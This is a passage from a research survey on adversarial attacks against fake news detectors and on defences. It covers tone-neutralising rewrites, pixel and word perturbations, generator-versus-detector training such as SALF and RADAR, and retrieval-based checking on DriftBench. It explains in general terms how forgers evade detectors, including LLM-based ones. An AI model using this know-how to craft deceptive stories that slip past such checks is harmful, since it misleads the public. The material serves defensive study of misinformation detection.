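| RoBERTa | 81.3% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 58.0% |
| SheepDog | 89.9% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 72.7% | 67.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 58.4% | 53.3% | 46.8% | 41.4% |

SheepDog was still the most accurate of the four, so its training on styles gave it some protection against a change of tone. The two general-purpose models lost fewer points, but they started from lower scores.

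Neutral wording was more useful to a forger than positive wording. Llama correctly rejected 267 of the false GossipCop stories in their original form. It accepted 128 of these (48%) after the rewriting model made them neutral, but only 26 after it made them positive and 34 after it made them negative. These counts measure a forger's success more closely than the F1 scores do, because they include only false stories that got through.

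The researchers' defence, AdSent, removes the tone from stories instead of training a detector on several tones. A language model rewrites every training story in a neutral tone, and Llama 3.1 8B learns from these versions to tell true stories from false ones. The system also neutralises each new story before judging it. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss, with no extra term for style.

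On neutral versions of the test stories, AdSent had an F1 of 87.8% on PolitiFact, close to its 89.9% on the originals, and 78.3% on GossipCop. SheepDog scored 83.0% on PolitiFact and 39.6% on GossipCop, where it classified only 7.3% of the true stories as true, even though its training had included rewrites in a neutral tone. The cause is unclear, but training on one model's neutral rewrites does not guarantee good results on another set.

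AdSent's scores on neutral stories are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks, since it was also trained on neutral stories. The SheepDog attacks, which imitate publishers, are a better test. On four versions of these attacks, AdSent scored between 84.4% and 87.7%, compared with 79.9% to 82.4% for the SheepDog detector. But AdSent uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is much larger than the base version of RoBERTa that SheepDog uses. Without a version of Llama trained on the original stories, it is impossible to tell how much of the advantage comes from neutral wording and how much from the larger model.

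Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 altered PolitiFact stories with their originals. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the rewriting model had changed quotations. Some of the losses in the first test may therefore be due to changes in content.

### How much machine-written text to include

SheepDog and AdStyle rewrite true and false stories alike, which helps prevent the detector from treating machine writing as a sign of falsehood.

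The celebrity-news experiments by Su and colleagues in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* also show the drawbacks of each mixture of human and machine text. The table gives results for the large version of RoBERTa, and "machine" refers to text from ChatGPT.

| True training stories | False training stories | Human true stories accepted | Machine true stories accepted | Human false stories caught | Machine false stories caught |
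|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| All human | Half machine | 80.7% | 19.5% | 75.4% | 99.8% |
| All human | All machine | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Half machine | Half machine | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |

In the first row, the detector was trained without machine-written stories, yet it caught 85.4% of the false ones. Adding machine-written false stories to the training data raised this to 99.8%, but the detector then rejected about four in five machine-written true stories. When the training data included both true and false machine-written stories, the detector caught more false stories by both people and machines, but it also rejected a third of the true stories written by people.

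If all four kinds of story were equally common, training on the mixture in the last row would give the highest accuracy, at 84.2%, compared with 81.7% for training on human text alone. The mixture would be a poor choice for a site where most stories are true and written by people, because the detector trained on it would wrongly flag 334 out of 1,000 such stories, compared with 163 for the detector trained on human text.

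Su and colleagues recommend training a detector on a smaller share of machine text than it is likely to encounter, and on human text alone when the topic stays the same. For unfamiliar topics they suggest adding some machine text, because this made accuracy fall less when they moved from celebrity to political stories. Despite the smaller fall, RoBERTa was less accurate on human-written true stories about politics after training on the mixture. It accepted 22.2% of them, compared with 31.4% after training on human text alone.

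ChatGPT's false stories tended to be shorter than the others. A detector could have used length as a clue, so the figures near 100% may not hold for a newer model or a forger who writes longer articles.

### Small changes to pixels and text features

A forger can also keep the wording and the visible picture and make changes that people barely notice. The standard defence is to train on the most damaging small change to each item:

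min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an item, y its correct label, f_θ the detector with its learned numbers θ, and L the loss. The inner maximum looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss. The outer minimum adjusts the detector to do well even on the item changed in this way. Developers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

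δ = ε · sign(∇_x L)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and usually finds a more damaging change.

Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. In a simple detector that multiplies each pixel value by a weight w_i and adds up the results, changing every value by up to ε can shift the score by as much as ε · Σ|w_i|. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 and the weights average 0.001 in size, the score can move by about 1.5. That is enough to lower the estimated probability that an item is false from 73% to 38%, so the detector would accept it.

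Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Developers can instead add a small change, δ, to the vectors that represent the words, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any real word. A detector trained on them may therefore still be fooled by the changes a forger can make. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* found that replacing individual words or characters could mislead common text classifiers without changing the meaning. Cristescu and Spînu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Fake News Detection with Adversarial Training*, found this weakness even in accurate detectors based on RoBERTa.

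Adding images to a text detector can give a forger another way to fool it. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, the image attacks did far more damage than the text attacks. All five detectors used the same public image encoder, VGG19, which made it easy to calculate damaging pixel changes.

A second medium helps only if it contributes more evidence than an attacker can remove. Suppose a detector adds up evidence of falsehood and flags any item with a total above 0. The text contributes 2, and the attacker can reduce that by at most 1, so a detector that reads only text still flags the item. The picture contributes 1, but invisible changes to it can reduce its contribution by 3. The attacker can therefore lower the combined total from 3 to −1, and the detector no longer flags the item.

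The researchers found that the five detectors relied heavily on the picture. When they paired false posts with genuine pictures from the same event, accuracy on the false posts fell to 6.4%. A forger could exploit this by attaching a real photograph, without calculating pixel changes. In one example, however, having both text and a picture did help. The detector still caught a false post after a change to either the text or the picture, and missed it only after changes to both.

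Resizing the pictures before running the detector disrupted the pixel changes and restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. A forger who knew about the resizing could account for it when calculating the changes, but the study did not test this.

The researchers used adversarial training only for text, with 1,000 altered examples. It helped EANN and MVAE, the two detectors that were sensitive to text attacks, but the researchers concluded that such attacks are hard to defend against without prior knowledge of them. They did not test whether adversarial training would protect against attacks on images, where the detectors were weakest.

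MADSL, a newer detector for image-text pairs, is trained on altered examples from the start. In *Fake news detection with GAN-augmented contrastive learning and multimodal attention*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine this training with contrastive learning, which brings together the vectors of items with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. A false item and its slightly altered copy should then have similar vectors and receive the same verdict.

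MADSL reached 85.3% accuracy on standard Twitter and Weibo datasets and lost only 1.1% under attack. The five older detectors also lost little when only the text changed, and a test with alterations like those in the training data would be easier than one with unfamiliar alterations. The figures don't show whether MADSL was tested on text-only or familiar alterations, so they are weak evidence that it could withstand a determined forger.

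### Removing traces of the event

Detectors can also learn shortcuts from the events in their training data. If most training posts about the Port Ellery bridge are false, a detector may learn to flag any post that mentions it, including a genuine notice that the bridge is closed for repairs.

Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced Event Adversarial Neural Networks (EANN) in 2018 to prevent this. As *Exploring the Role of Visual Content in Fake News Detection* (2020) explains, EANN has three parts. A feature extractor turns the text and picture into a vector h, a fake news detector uses h to predict whether the post is true, and an event discriminator uses h to predict which event it is about. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) describes the training as a contest in which the extractor learns to reveal as little as possible about the event.

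If L_d is the loss for wrong verdicts and L_e the loss for wrong guesses about the event, the discriminator minimises L_e while the extractor minimises

L_d − λ · L_e

The extractor does better when the verdict is right and the guess about the event is wrong. The number λ sets the weight on hiding the event.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator makes it possible to train all three parts together. It passes h on to the discriminator unchanged. When the training signal comes back, the layer multiplies it by −λ, so an adjustment that would have helped the discriminator becomes one that hinders it. With η as the step size, the extractor's learned numbers θ change by

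θ ← θ − η (∂L_d/∂θ − λ · ∂L_e/∂θ)

*Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) applies the same layer to disaster tweets, to help a classifier trained on earlier disasters classify tweets about a new one.

If the training data contain ten equally common events and h reveals nothing about them, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and its loss is log 10, or about 2.3. Full concealment is not always compatible with good verdicts. If some events in the data have only true posts and all the others only false ones, knowing the event is enough to know the label. Any features that help predict the label must then also reveal something about the event:

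I(h; event) ≥ I(h; label)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A high λ would force the extractor to discard useful evidence. Event-adversarial training therefore works best when the data include both true and false posts about the same events.

*Multi-modal Misinformation Detection* (2022) describes EANN as a way to detect fake news about newly arrived events. It defends against distribution shift but offers little protection against a forger. Its discriminator penalises features that identify the event, such as the name of a bridge, but not a sensational tone that false stories about many events share. The detector may even rely more on tone as a result, which would make it easier to mislead with a sober rewrite.

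The attacks in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* support this distinction. Two of the five detectors, EANN and BDANN, had been trained against a discriminator that identified events but did not alter posts. Changing the pixels still reduced their accuracy to about 30%, as it did for the other three. EANN was also one of the two detectors most sensitive to changes in the text.

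## Does training a generator and a detector against each other help?

Developers can also train a detector against a generator that learns. The generator writes false stories, finds out which ones the detector caught and tries again, while the detector trains on each new batch. The best evidence that this helps comes from RADAR, a text system from 2026. Its detector scored about 3 to 6 points higher in ROC-AUC than the same detector trained on stories from a generator that did not learn, but this gain comes from single training runs on one dataset. In SALF, another text system, the generator improved far more than the detector.

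### The game behind a GAN

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the detector to the police. The generator G turns random noise z into an item G(z), such as a picture. The detector D estimates the probability that an item is real. Both networks train on the same objective:

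min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real items and the second over generated ones. The detector raises the total by giving real items scores near 1 and generated items scores near 0. The generator lowers it by producing items that the detector scores as real. Training alternates between one or more detector steps and one generator step.

If the generator stays fixed, there is a simple formula for the best possible detector. Suppose an item x makes up a share p_real(x) of real items and p_fake(x) of generated ones. It then contributes p_real log D + p_fake log(1 − D) to the objective. This is largest where p_real/D = p_fake/(1 − D), which gives

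D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

Suppose a detector can tell only whether a story is sober or sensational, and 80% of real stories are sober. The table shows how well it would do against three forgers if half of all stories were real.

| Forger's share of sober stories | D* for a sober story | D* for a sensational story | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 70% |
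| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 60% |

The generator does best when its stories have exactly the same mix of sober and sensational as real news. If it writes only sober stories, the detector can safely classify every sensational story as real and assign the sober ones a higher probability of being fake.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches its optimum only when its output has the same distribution as the real data. The best possible detector, D*, then gives every item a probability of ½ of being real. Their proof that training reaches this point assumes that the detector reaches its best response at every step and that the generator can adjust its distribution directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives a similar condition for convergence. Real networks can adjust only their parameters, so the proof does not guarantee that their training will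 converge. A generator may also settle on a few outputs that fool the current detector. For example, a news generator might keep producing stories about the same bridge collapse, and the detector would learn little about other kinds of fake news.

When the goal is to make realistic pictures, training has succeeded once the detector can only guess, but a news detector that can only guess has failed. If the forger's style matches that of real news, a detector that judges style alone can only guess whether the report from Port Ellery is true, even though the bridge is still standing and the report is false.

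Outside evidence gives the detector a way out. If it sees both the story x and some evidence e, the formula becomes

D*(x, e) = p_real(x, e) / (p_real(x, e) + p_fake(x, e))

Evidence of normal traffic on a bridge will often accompany a false report that the bridge collapsed, but rarely a true one. The forger cannot remove this difference by writing better and would have to change the evidence or choose a claim it does not cover.

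### Why text needs a different kind of feedback

In a GAN that makes pictures, the detector can show the generator how to improve. A small change in the generator's parameters θ slightly changes the pixels x, which slightly changes the objective V:

∂V/∂θ = ∂V/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

A language model breaks this chain when it picks a word. Suppose a small change in θ raises the probability of "collapsed" from 61% to 62%. If the model always picks the most likely word, the text stays the same and ∂x/∂θ is zero. A larger change in θ may replace the word, but the switch is abrupt, so it doesn't provide a usable gradient either.

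SeqGAN, a 2017 system, worked around this with reinforcement learning, using the detector's score as a reward. *RADAR* notes that such training is often unstable and that the resulting models often write worse than ones trained simply to predict text. A score also provides little information about what the generator should change. Recent systems therefore use an existing language model as the generator and give it written criticism.

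*LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used GPT-3.5 as both generator and detector. The generator turned real news from the Chinese site Sina into false stories and explained how it had made each one deceptive. If the detector caught a story, the generator used the detector's reasons to revise its strategy, and if the detector missed it, the detector learned from the generator's explanation. The detector then practised on labelled news while a third copy of the model explained the detector's mistakes.

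On Weibo21, LLM-GAN's detector had an F1 score, averaged over true and false stories, of 80.4%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-3.5 given a few solved examples. On GossipCop, the detector scored 82.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.2%. Without practice on labelled news, the detector scored 76.0% on Weibo21 and 76.5% on GossipCop, so competing against the generator may account for about half of the gain. The tests used the datasets' existing stories, so they do not show how well the detector would withstand a forger who adapts. In one failure, the detector accepted as true a report about a technology forum in Shanghai in which only a name was false.

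### SALF: the forger gains more than the detector

Tian, Ho and Chen also used written instructions and criticism in *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, or SALF, which they presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025. Neither side's parameters change. Each round has four steps:

1. DeepSeek V3 rewrites a false story from Weibo21 or GossipCop.
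2. Several copies of GPT-4o mini debate whether the story is true. They make opening statements, question and rebut each other, and then close. A judge, also a language model, decides which side was more convincing.
3. Another model reads the debate and lists the weaknesses it exposed in the story. This list serves as the loss.
4. A model uses the list to propose changes to the generator's instructions, which serve as the gradient. Another model then rewrites the instructions.

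The detector's instructions change only when it misses a false story. The program then takes the deception strategy from the generator's instructions and gives it to the debaters who argue that the story is false. A platform would not normally have a forger's instructions, so it could not copy this step directly.

The table shows the F1 on false stories for five other detectors before and after one round of rewriting. ENDEF is a small trained model, and ARG combines a small model with guidance from a large one. ARG-D is a version of ARG that does not need the large model when it classifies a story.

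| Detector | Weibo21, original | Weibo21, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 18.6% | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.3% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 11.9% |
| ENDEF | 71.1% | 49.5% | 61.1% | 58.7% |
| ARG | 76.4% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 56.5% |
| ARG-D | 74.5% | 36.0% | 61.9% | 50.1% |

The general-purpose models lost the most, while the trained detectors held up better, especially ENDEF on GossipCop. This is possibly because all the true GossipCop stories come from E! Online, and polishing a false story does not necessarily make it resemble that site's house style. A second round of rewriting reduced ARG's F1 further, to 51.6% on Weibo21 and 50.4% on GossipCop.

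The debating detector improved much less. After it received the generator's strategy, its recall on the rewritten stories rose from 16.5% to 21.7% on Weibo21 and from 44.9% to 53.4% on GossipCop. It still missed almost four in five of the rewritten Weibo21 stories.

This test contained only false stories, so accuracy was the same as recall and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The reported rises in F1, of 7.3 and 7.7 points, add no information. With no true stories there can be no false alarms, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall r:

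F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

False alarms are a particular concern because only the debaters arguing that a story was false received new instructions, which could also help them win debates about true stories.

As in the attacks by Bethany and colleagues, some of the forger's success may come from weakening the stories' claims. In one published example, the original says that Kanye West's outburst at a fashion show pushed Kim Kardashian over the edge, while the rewrite says that his behaviour reportedly caused tension between the couple. Both suggest trouble in the marriage, but the rewrite claims less and would be harder to disprove.

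Human evaluators found that 98% of the rewritten stories kept the original meaning, so the generator probably didn't often replace a false story with a harmless one. But evaluators could reasonably judge that the two Kardashian stories mean the same thing, even though one is more cautious. Testing whether the stories are equally false would require comparing each claim with the facts.

The rewritten stories also fooled human evaluators, who judged 100 rewritten false stories and 100 true ones for each dataset. Judging by their scores, they caught about 40 of the false stories from Weibo21 and 14 from GossipCop. They caught about 67 of the original false Weibo21 stories, if that test also used 100 false and 100 true stories. The size of the drop for GossipCop is uncertain because the published accuracy and F1 scores for its original stories are hard to reconcile.

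### RADAR: five rounds with evidence on both sides

RADAR starts from true articles and lets both sides search an archive of real news. It uses the dataset that Chen and colleagues released after their experiment with six rounds of rewriting. The detector is DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model that is cheap to retrain. The generator is one of three models with about 4 billion parameters: Qwen3, Gemma 3 or Phi-3.5-mini. Training takes five rounds:

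1. The generator rewrites the same 500 real articles, using three related articles for each as models of style. It falsifies each one in one of five ways, such as changing a name, a number or the cause of an event.
2. The detector reads each rewritten article with three related passages from the archive and estimates the probability that the article is real.
3. If that estimate is 50% or lower, a language model writes a critique with suggestions for the next attempt. Otherwise the generator receives only the score.
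4. The detector trains on the 500 false articles and 500 new real ones. The generator starts the next round with the feedback and an example of a rewrite that fooled the detector.

The critique draws on the five words that influenced the detector most. RADAR finds them with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral baseline x⁰ and moves gradually towards the vectors x that represent the actual text. Along the way, it adds up how much each number i in those vectors affects the detector's output:

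IG_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂D(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂x_i dα

The gradient can be used here because it only has to pass through the detector. It identifies the words that influenced the verdict, and the generator receives this information in the written critique.

In one example, a real report said that the police did not yet know what had caused an explosion. The false version blamed a badly sealed gas line and cited a city inspector. The critique listed "inspector" and "renovation" among the suspicious words and advised the generator to keep the uncertainty if the investigation was still under way. Following this advice could remove the false claim, but RADAR labels every rewritten article as false without checking, so some training labels may be wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest human evaluation of the factual changes as future work.

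The table shows the detector's ROC-AUC, in percent, after three kinds of training. In the two comparison methods, the generator stayed fixed, and the detector received its 2,500 false articles either all at once or in five rounds. All three detectors had access to the archive.

| Test stories | Generator used in training | Fixed generator, all at once | Fixed generator, five rounds | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
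| Original dataset | Qwen3 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| Original dataset | Gemma 3 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 75.1 |
| Original dataset | Phi-3.5-mini | 64.1 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| False stories by GPT-5.3 Instant | Qwen3 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| False stories by GPT-5.3 Instant | Gemma 3 | 65.9 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| False stories by GPT-5.3 Instant | Phi-3.5-mini | 64.9 | 66.5 | 69.6 |

RADAR was 2.8 to 5.7 points ahead of the better comparison method on the original dataset and 3.1 to 5.3 points ahead on the stories by GPT-5.3 Instant. That model took no part in the training, so RADAR's detector had learned more than how to recognise the generator it trained against. However, GPT-5.3 Instant received no feedback from the detector, and the study did not test the finished detector against a new forger who could keep revising a story until it passed.

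The researchers also removed parts of RADAR to see how much each contributed. The table again shows ROC-AUC in percent, on the original dataset.

| Version | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADAR | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| No written critiques | 71.2 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| No examples of successful rewrites | 70.8 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Neither critiques nor examples | 66.5 | 72.5 | 71.2 |
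| Archive for the detector only | 71.9 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| Archive for the generator only | 61.7 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| No archive | 59.4 | 53.7 | 65.9 |

The detector's access to the archive mattered most. Without it, the ROC-AUC fell by 7 to 15 points, whereas removing the critiques lowered it by 3 points or less. The archive helped only when it contained text similar to the article. Ma and colleagues measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. When the score was below 0.25, the ROC-AUC was 60.9 both with and without the archive. Above that, the archive added 9 to 11 points. An invented collapse in a small town like Port Ellery could easily have little overlap with the archive.

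The benefit of training the two against each other is less certain, because each result comes from a single training run. In the version without critiques or examples, the generator changed very little, since it learned only through one small adjustment per round, based on one successful article. Its detector should therefore have scored about the same as one trained against a fixed generator. With Qwen3, however, it scored 66.5, almost 5 points below the detector trained in five rounds on a fixed generator's stories. If chance or a minor difference in the set-up can lower a score by 5 points, it could also account for much of RADAR's lead.

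RADAR's scores also depend on how many passages it retrieves. With one or five passages instead of three, they fell to between 65.0 and 72.1. The scores for three passages in this comparison are identical to the main results, which suggests that the researchers chose the number using the test data. If so, the reported scores could be somewhat higher than RADAR would get on new articles.

Still, RADAR beat both comparison methods with all three generators, on both sets of stories, with and without the archive. This consistency makes it less likely that the whole gain is due to chance, but the comparisons share test stories and trained detectors, so they are not independent.

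It is also unclear whether RADAR's detector recognises false articles or, like a GAN's detector, only generated ones. In both the training and the test data, language models wrote all of the false articles and none of the true ones.

Ma and colleagues used only one dataset because few others met their requirements. They needed pairs of true and false articles with an archive from the same period, and they wanted news from after early 2021, when most of DeBERTa's training data ends. With older news, the detector could have relied on facts from its training data.

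### Training on pictures and text together

No published system appears to train a forger of both stories and their pictures against a fake news detector. The closest is *AIRD* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which predates current image generators. It trained a forger to attach false labels to genuine photographs, as in an out-of-context pair. The labels named a landmark, a person or the painter of a picture. The researchers did not use full captions because generating natural text was still an unsolved problem.

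For each photograph, the forger finds three similar pictures with other labels. Given a photograph of the Port Ellery bridge, it might find three other bridges of the same type and choose the name of one of them. To keep the gradient intact, it gives each candidate a score s_k and blends the vectors of the three labels using the weights

c_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the label with the highest score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, that label has a weight of 67% when τ is 1 and over 99.99% when τ is 0.1. The weights still change smoothly with the scores, so the detector can train the forger as in an ordinary GAN.

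The detector searches the same collection of verified pictures, once with the photograph and once with the claimed label, and checks whether the results agree. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of a version trained without the forger, both on false labels chosen at random and on labels taken from the most similar picture.

| Dataset | Trained without the forger | Trained with the forger |
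|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 90% | 94% |
| Faces | 90% | 93% |
| Paintings | 76% | 77% |

Both versions were tested on random false labels and labels from similar pictures, so the comparison shows that training with the forger also helped against false labels the forger had not chosen. The gain may not carry over to whole news stories, because a news caption can be false in many more ways than a label, such as in what it says happened or when.

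Some systems train a generator to help the detector rather than oppose it. In *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the generator divides a post's text into segments and draws a picture for each, because the original picture often shows only part of the story. The researchers train it to make pictures that help the detector tell true posts from false ones. This improved the detector, but it doesn't prepare it for a forger who is trying to hide the signs that a post is false.

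*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains two models against each other on pictures, but not on news. One model edits a picture to mislead the other, which has to answer a question about it. Ready-made editing models often added the object that the question was about, which could change the correct answer, so the attacker needed separate training before the two models could be trained against each other.

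A similar system for news would also have to make sure that its false items stay false. For Weibo26, the dataset from *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, reviewers only had to check a fixed set of items. Training a generator and a detector against each other would require checking the text, the image and their combined claim in every round.

### Does this research help forgers?

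Training a detector this way also produces a better generator of fake news. SALF is the clearest case, since its generator improved far more than its detector. SALF also takes little computation, using about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per story in each round. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people could use RADAR's critiques and its search for realistic examples to write more deceptive stories.

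The researchers reply that forgers already adapt to detectors, so defenders need to find the weaknesses first. Tian and colleagues add that they ran their experiments offline, that SALF is too complex for most non-experts to misuse, and that they share the code only with verified researchers. Ma and colleagues recommend limiting and logging the use of such generators and having people review the results. The LLM-GAN team, which added its system to an Alibaba Cloud platform, recommends checking users' inputs and keeping people involved in decisions.

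SALF's complexity offers limited protection against misuse, because SALF uses ordinary language models through a standard interface and needs no training of its own. The SALF and RADAR papers also print instructions given to their generators, which makes the research easier to check but reveals part of what the restrictions on SALF's code are supposed to protect. Keeping RADAR's trained generator private would achieve little, since its parameters barely changed and a forger could get most of the benefit from the critiques and examples.

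Publishing the trained detector could help forgers evade it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), a study of AI-made video, warns that any determined adversary who has a trained detector can learn to hide the signs it detects. The same would apply to a text detector like RADAR's. Developers could instead let outside researchers test the detector through a service that limits the number of queries. This would slow forgers, but would also make the detector's mistakes harder for others to find.

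## Does checking outside evidence protect a detector?

Outside evidence makes detectors more accurate, but it helps less against generated pictures than against recycled ones. In the experiments on text, GPT-4o did far better with Google than without it on stories that a forger had rewritten six times, and RADAR's detector lost 7 to 15 points without its archive. A search often finds less for an image-text pair, because a newly generated picture has no earlier copy online. A forger can also plant false documents for the search to return.

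The right evidence also helps models judge image-text pairs. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested open vision-language models on real social media posts without evidence, with evidence drawn from human fact-checks, and with access to the open web. The fact-check evidence made the verdicts more accurate and the explanations more faithful to the sources, though the models still struggled to base their reasoning on it. The fact-check condition is close to a best case, because a person had already found the relevant documents.

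### What a search finds for a new picture

Most retrieval systems still follow the procedure of Abdelnabi and colleagues. They search with the picture and with the text, compare the results with the image-text pair, and give a verdict. Running such a system has become cheap. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich, 2026) describes one that searches a text collection, runs a reverse image search and passes everything to GPT-5.1 in one request. It came third in a competition on checking image-text claims and cost an average of 1.3 US cents per check.

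A reverse image search typically converts each picture in its index into a vector or a short fingerprint, then returns the stored pictures closest to the query. Cropping or resizing a photograph changes its fingerprint only a little, so a recycled photograph still matches its earlier copies.

A picture generated this morning is not in the search index. A search for the generated picture of the Port Ellery bridge will return similar pictures whose captions describe other bridges. The lack of a match is weak evidence that a picture is generated, because a reporter's new photograph has no earlier copy either. Suppose 2% of the pairs on a platform contain a generated picture, and the search finds no match for 90% of those and 60% of the rest. A failed search then raises the chance that a picture is generated from 2% to only 3%.

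The verdict then depends on the text search, which has to find more than pages on the right subject. *SAFE-MR* (2026) distinguishes the relevance of evidence from its sufficiency and from the independence of its sources. A page about resurfacing work on the Port Ellery bridge is relevant to the collapse story, but it does not show whether the bridge is standing today. Ten sites that copied the same agency report count as one independent source.

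### DriftBench: the same news with a new picture

Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Drifting Away from Truth*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, measured what happens when the picture is new. They took 2,000 true pairs and 2,000 out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings and made six further versions. The resulting dataset, DriftBench, has 16,000 items in eight categories:

| Label | Picture | Text |
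|---|---|---|
| True | Original photograph | Original |
| True | Regenerated | Original |
| True | Original photograph | Reworded |
| True | Regenerated | Reworded |
| False | Photograph from another story | Original |
| False | Regenerated version of that photograph | Original |
| False | Original photograph | Invented |
| False | Generated from the invented text | Invented |

GPT-4o wrote the new texts. A version of the image generator FLUX.1 produced the regenerated pictures from the photographs, keeping the content similar.

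The researchers tested three general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Plus) and three specialised systems built on vision-language models (SNIFFER, CMIE and LEMMA). For each image and caption, they collected evidence from a text search and from the titles of web pages that carried the image. The table compares results for the same captions paired with the original photographs and with regenerated ones.

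| Detector | Accuracy | True pairs accepted | False pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% → 64.4% | 75.6% → 35.7% | 91.1% → 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% → 72.4% | 89.2% → 53.5% | 87.5% → 91.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7% → 63.7% | 91.1% → 62.7% | 56.3% → 64.7% |
| CMIE | 90.9% → 72.4% | 93.6% → 72.8% | 88.2% → 72.1% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% → 73.5% | 93.2% → 76.0% | 76.2% → 71.1% |
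| LEMMA | 79.6% → 68.9% | 92.8% → 83.1% | 66.5% → 54.7% |

GPT-4o-mini would flag 244 out of 1,000 true stories as fake with their original photographs, and 643 with regenerated ones. Li and colleagues describe a general shift towards the verdict "fake". This description fits the three general-purpose models, which also caught a few more false pairs, but the specialised systems became worse at recognising both true and false pairs.

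Rewording the text but keeping the original photograph made little difference, lowering the share of true stories that a detector accepted by at most 5.5 percentage points.

A new picture can change a detector's verdict. In one example, a caption reported that a 27-year-old known for his partying was returning to Afghanistan, and the photograph showed Prince Harry in military clothing. Web pages confirmed that the photograph came from his service there, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the pair. With the regenerated picture, the search returned pages about helicopters. GPT-4o-mini identified a soldier in an Apache helicopter and rejected the pair because the caption didn't mention helicopters.

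Both the picture and the evidence had changed, so the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers sorted the errors by hand and attributed errors on true pairs more often to a misreading of the picture, and errors on false pairs more often to the evidence.

For the invented Port Ellery collapse, the most relevant results are those for pairs whose picture and text were both generated. The appendix to *Drifting Away from Truth* lists these results under the wrong category name, but they can be identified because only one false category has both a new picture and a new text. GPT-4o-mini caught 64.2% of these pairs and Claude 75.5%. The specialised systems caught far fewer: LEMMA 25.5%, CMIE 23.1% and SNIFFER 17.9%.

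In one of these pairs, the caption said that Donald Trump had praised Ted Cruz's convention speech as a bold move, and the picture showed a crowd at a political event. SNIFFER accepted the pair because the crowd suited the caption and the search had found a page title about a big crowd. The title was relevant but contained nothing about what Trump had said.

Part of the failure comes from the wording of the instructions, which asked the general-purpose models whether there was misinformation "between" the picture and the text. When the picture is generated from the text, the two agree, so "no" is a defensible answer even if the event never happened. A detector facing such pairs needs to check whether the event took place as well as whether the picture matches the text.

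### Is a true story with a synthetic photograph true?

DriftBench labels a pair as real if the caption is true, even when the picture has been regenerated. Three graduate students compared samples of the altered pairs with their originals and found that 98.6% of the true pairs kept their core meaning. But a detector could be right to reject such a pair, because a synthetic photograph cannot document an event. If the regenerated soldier no longer looks like Prince Harry, the picture may also show the wrong person.

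Other researchers classify AI-generated images differently. *MIC* (2026) pairs true claims with AI-generated images that broadly show the event but get one detail wrong, and treats that detail as the error to explain. The benchmark behind *EviScene* has 2,073 generated images labelled "supported", but only after two experts checked each one against factual references and a third resolved any disagreements.

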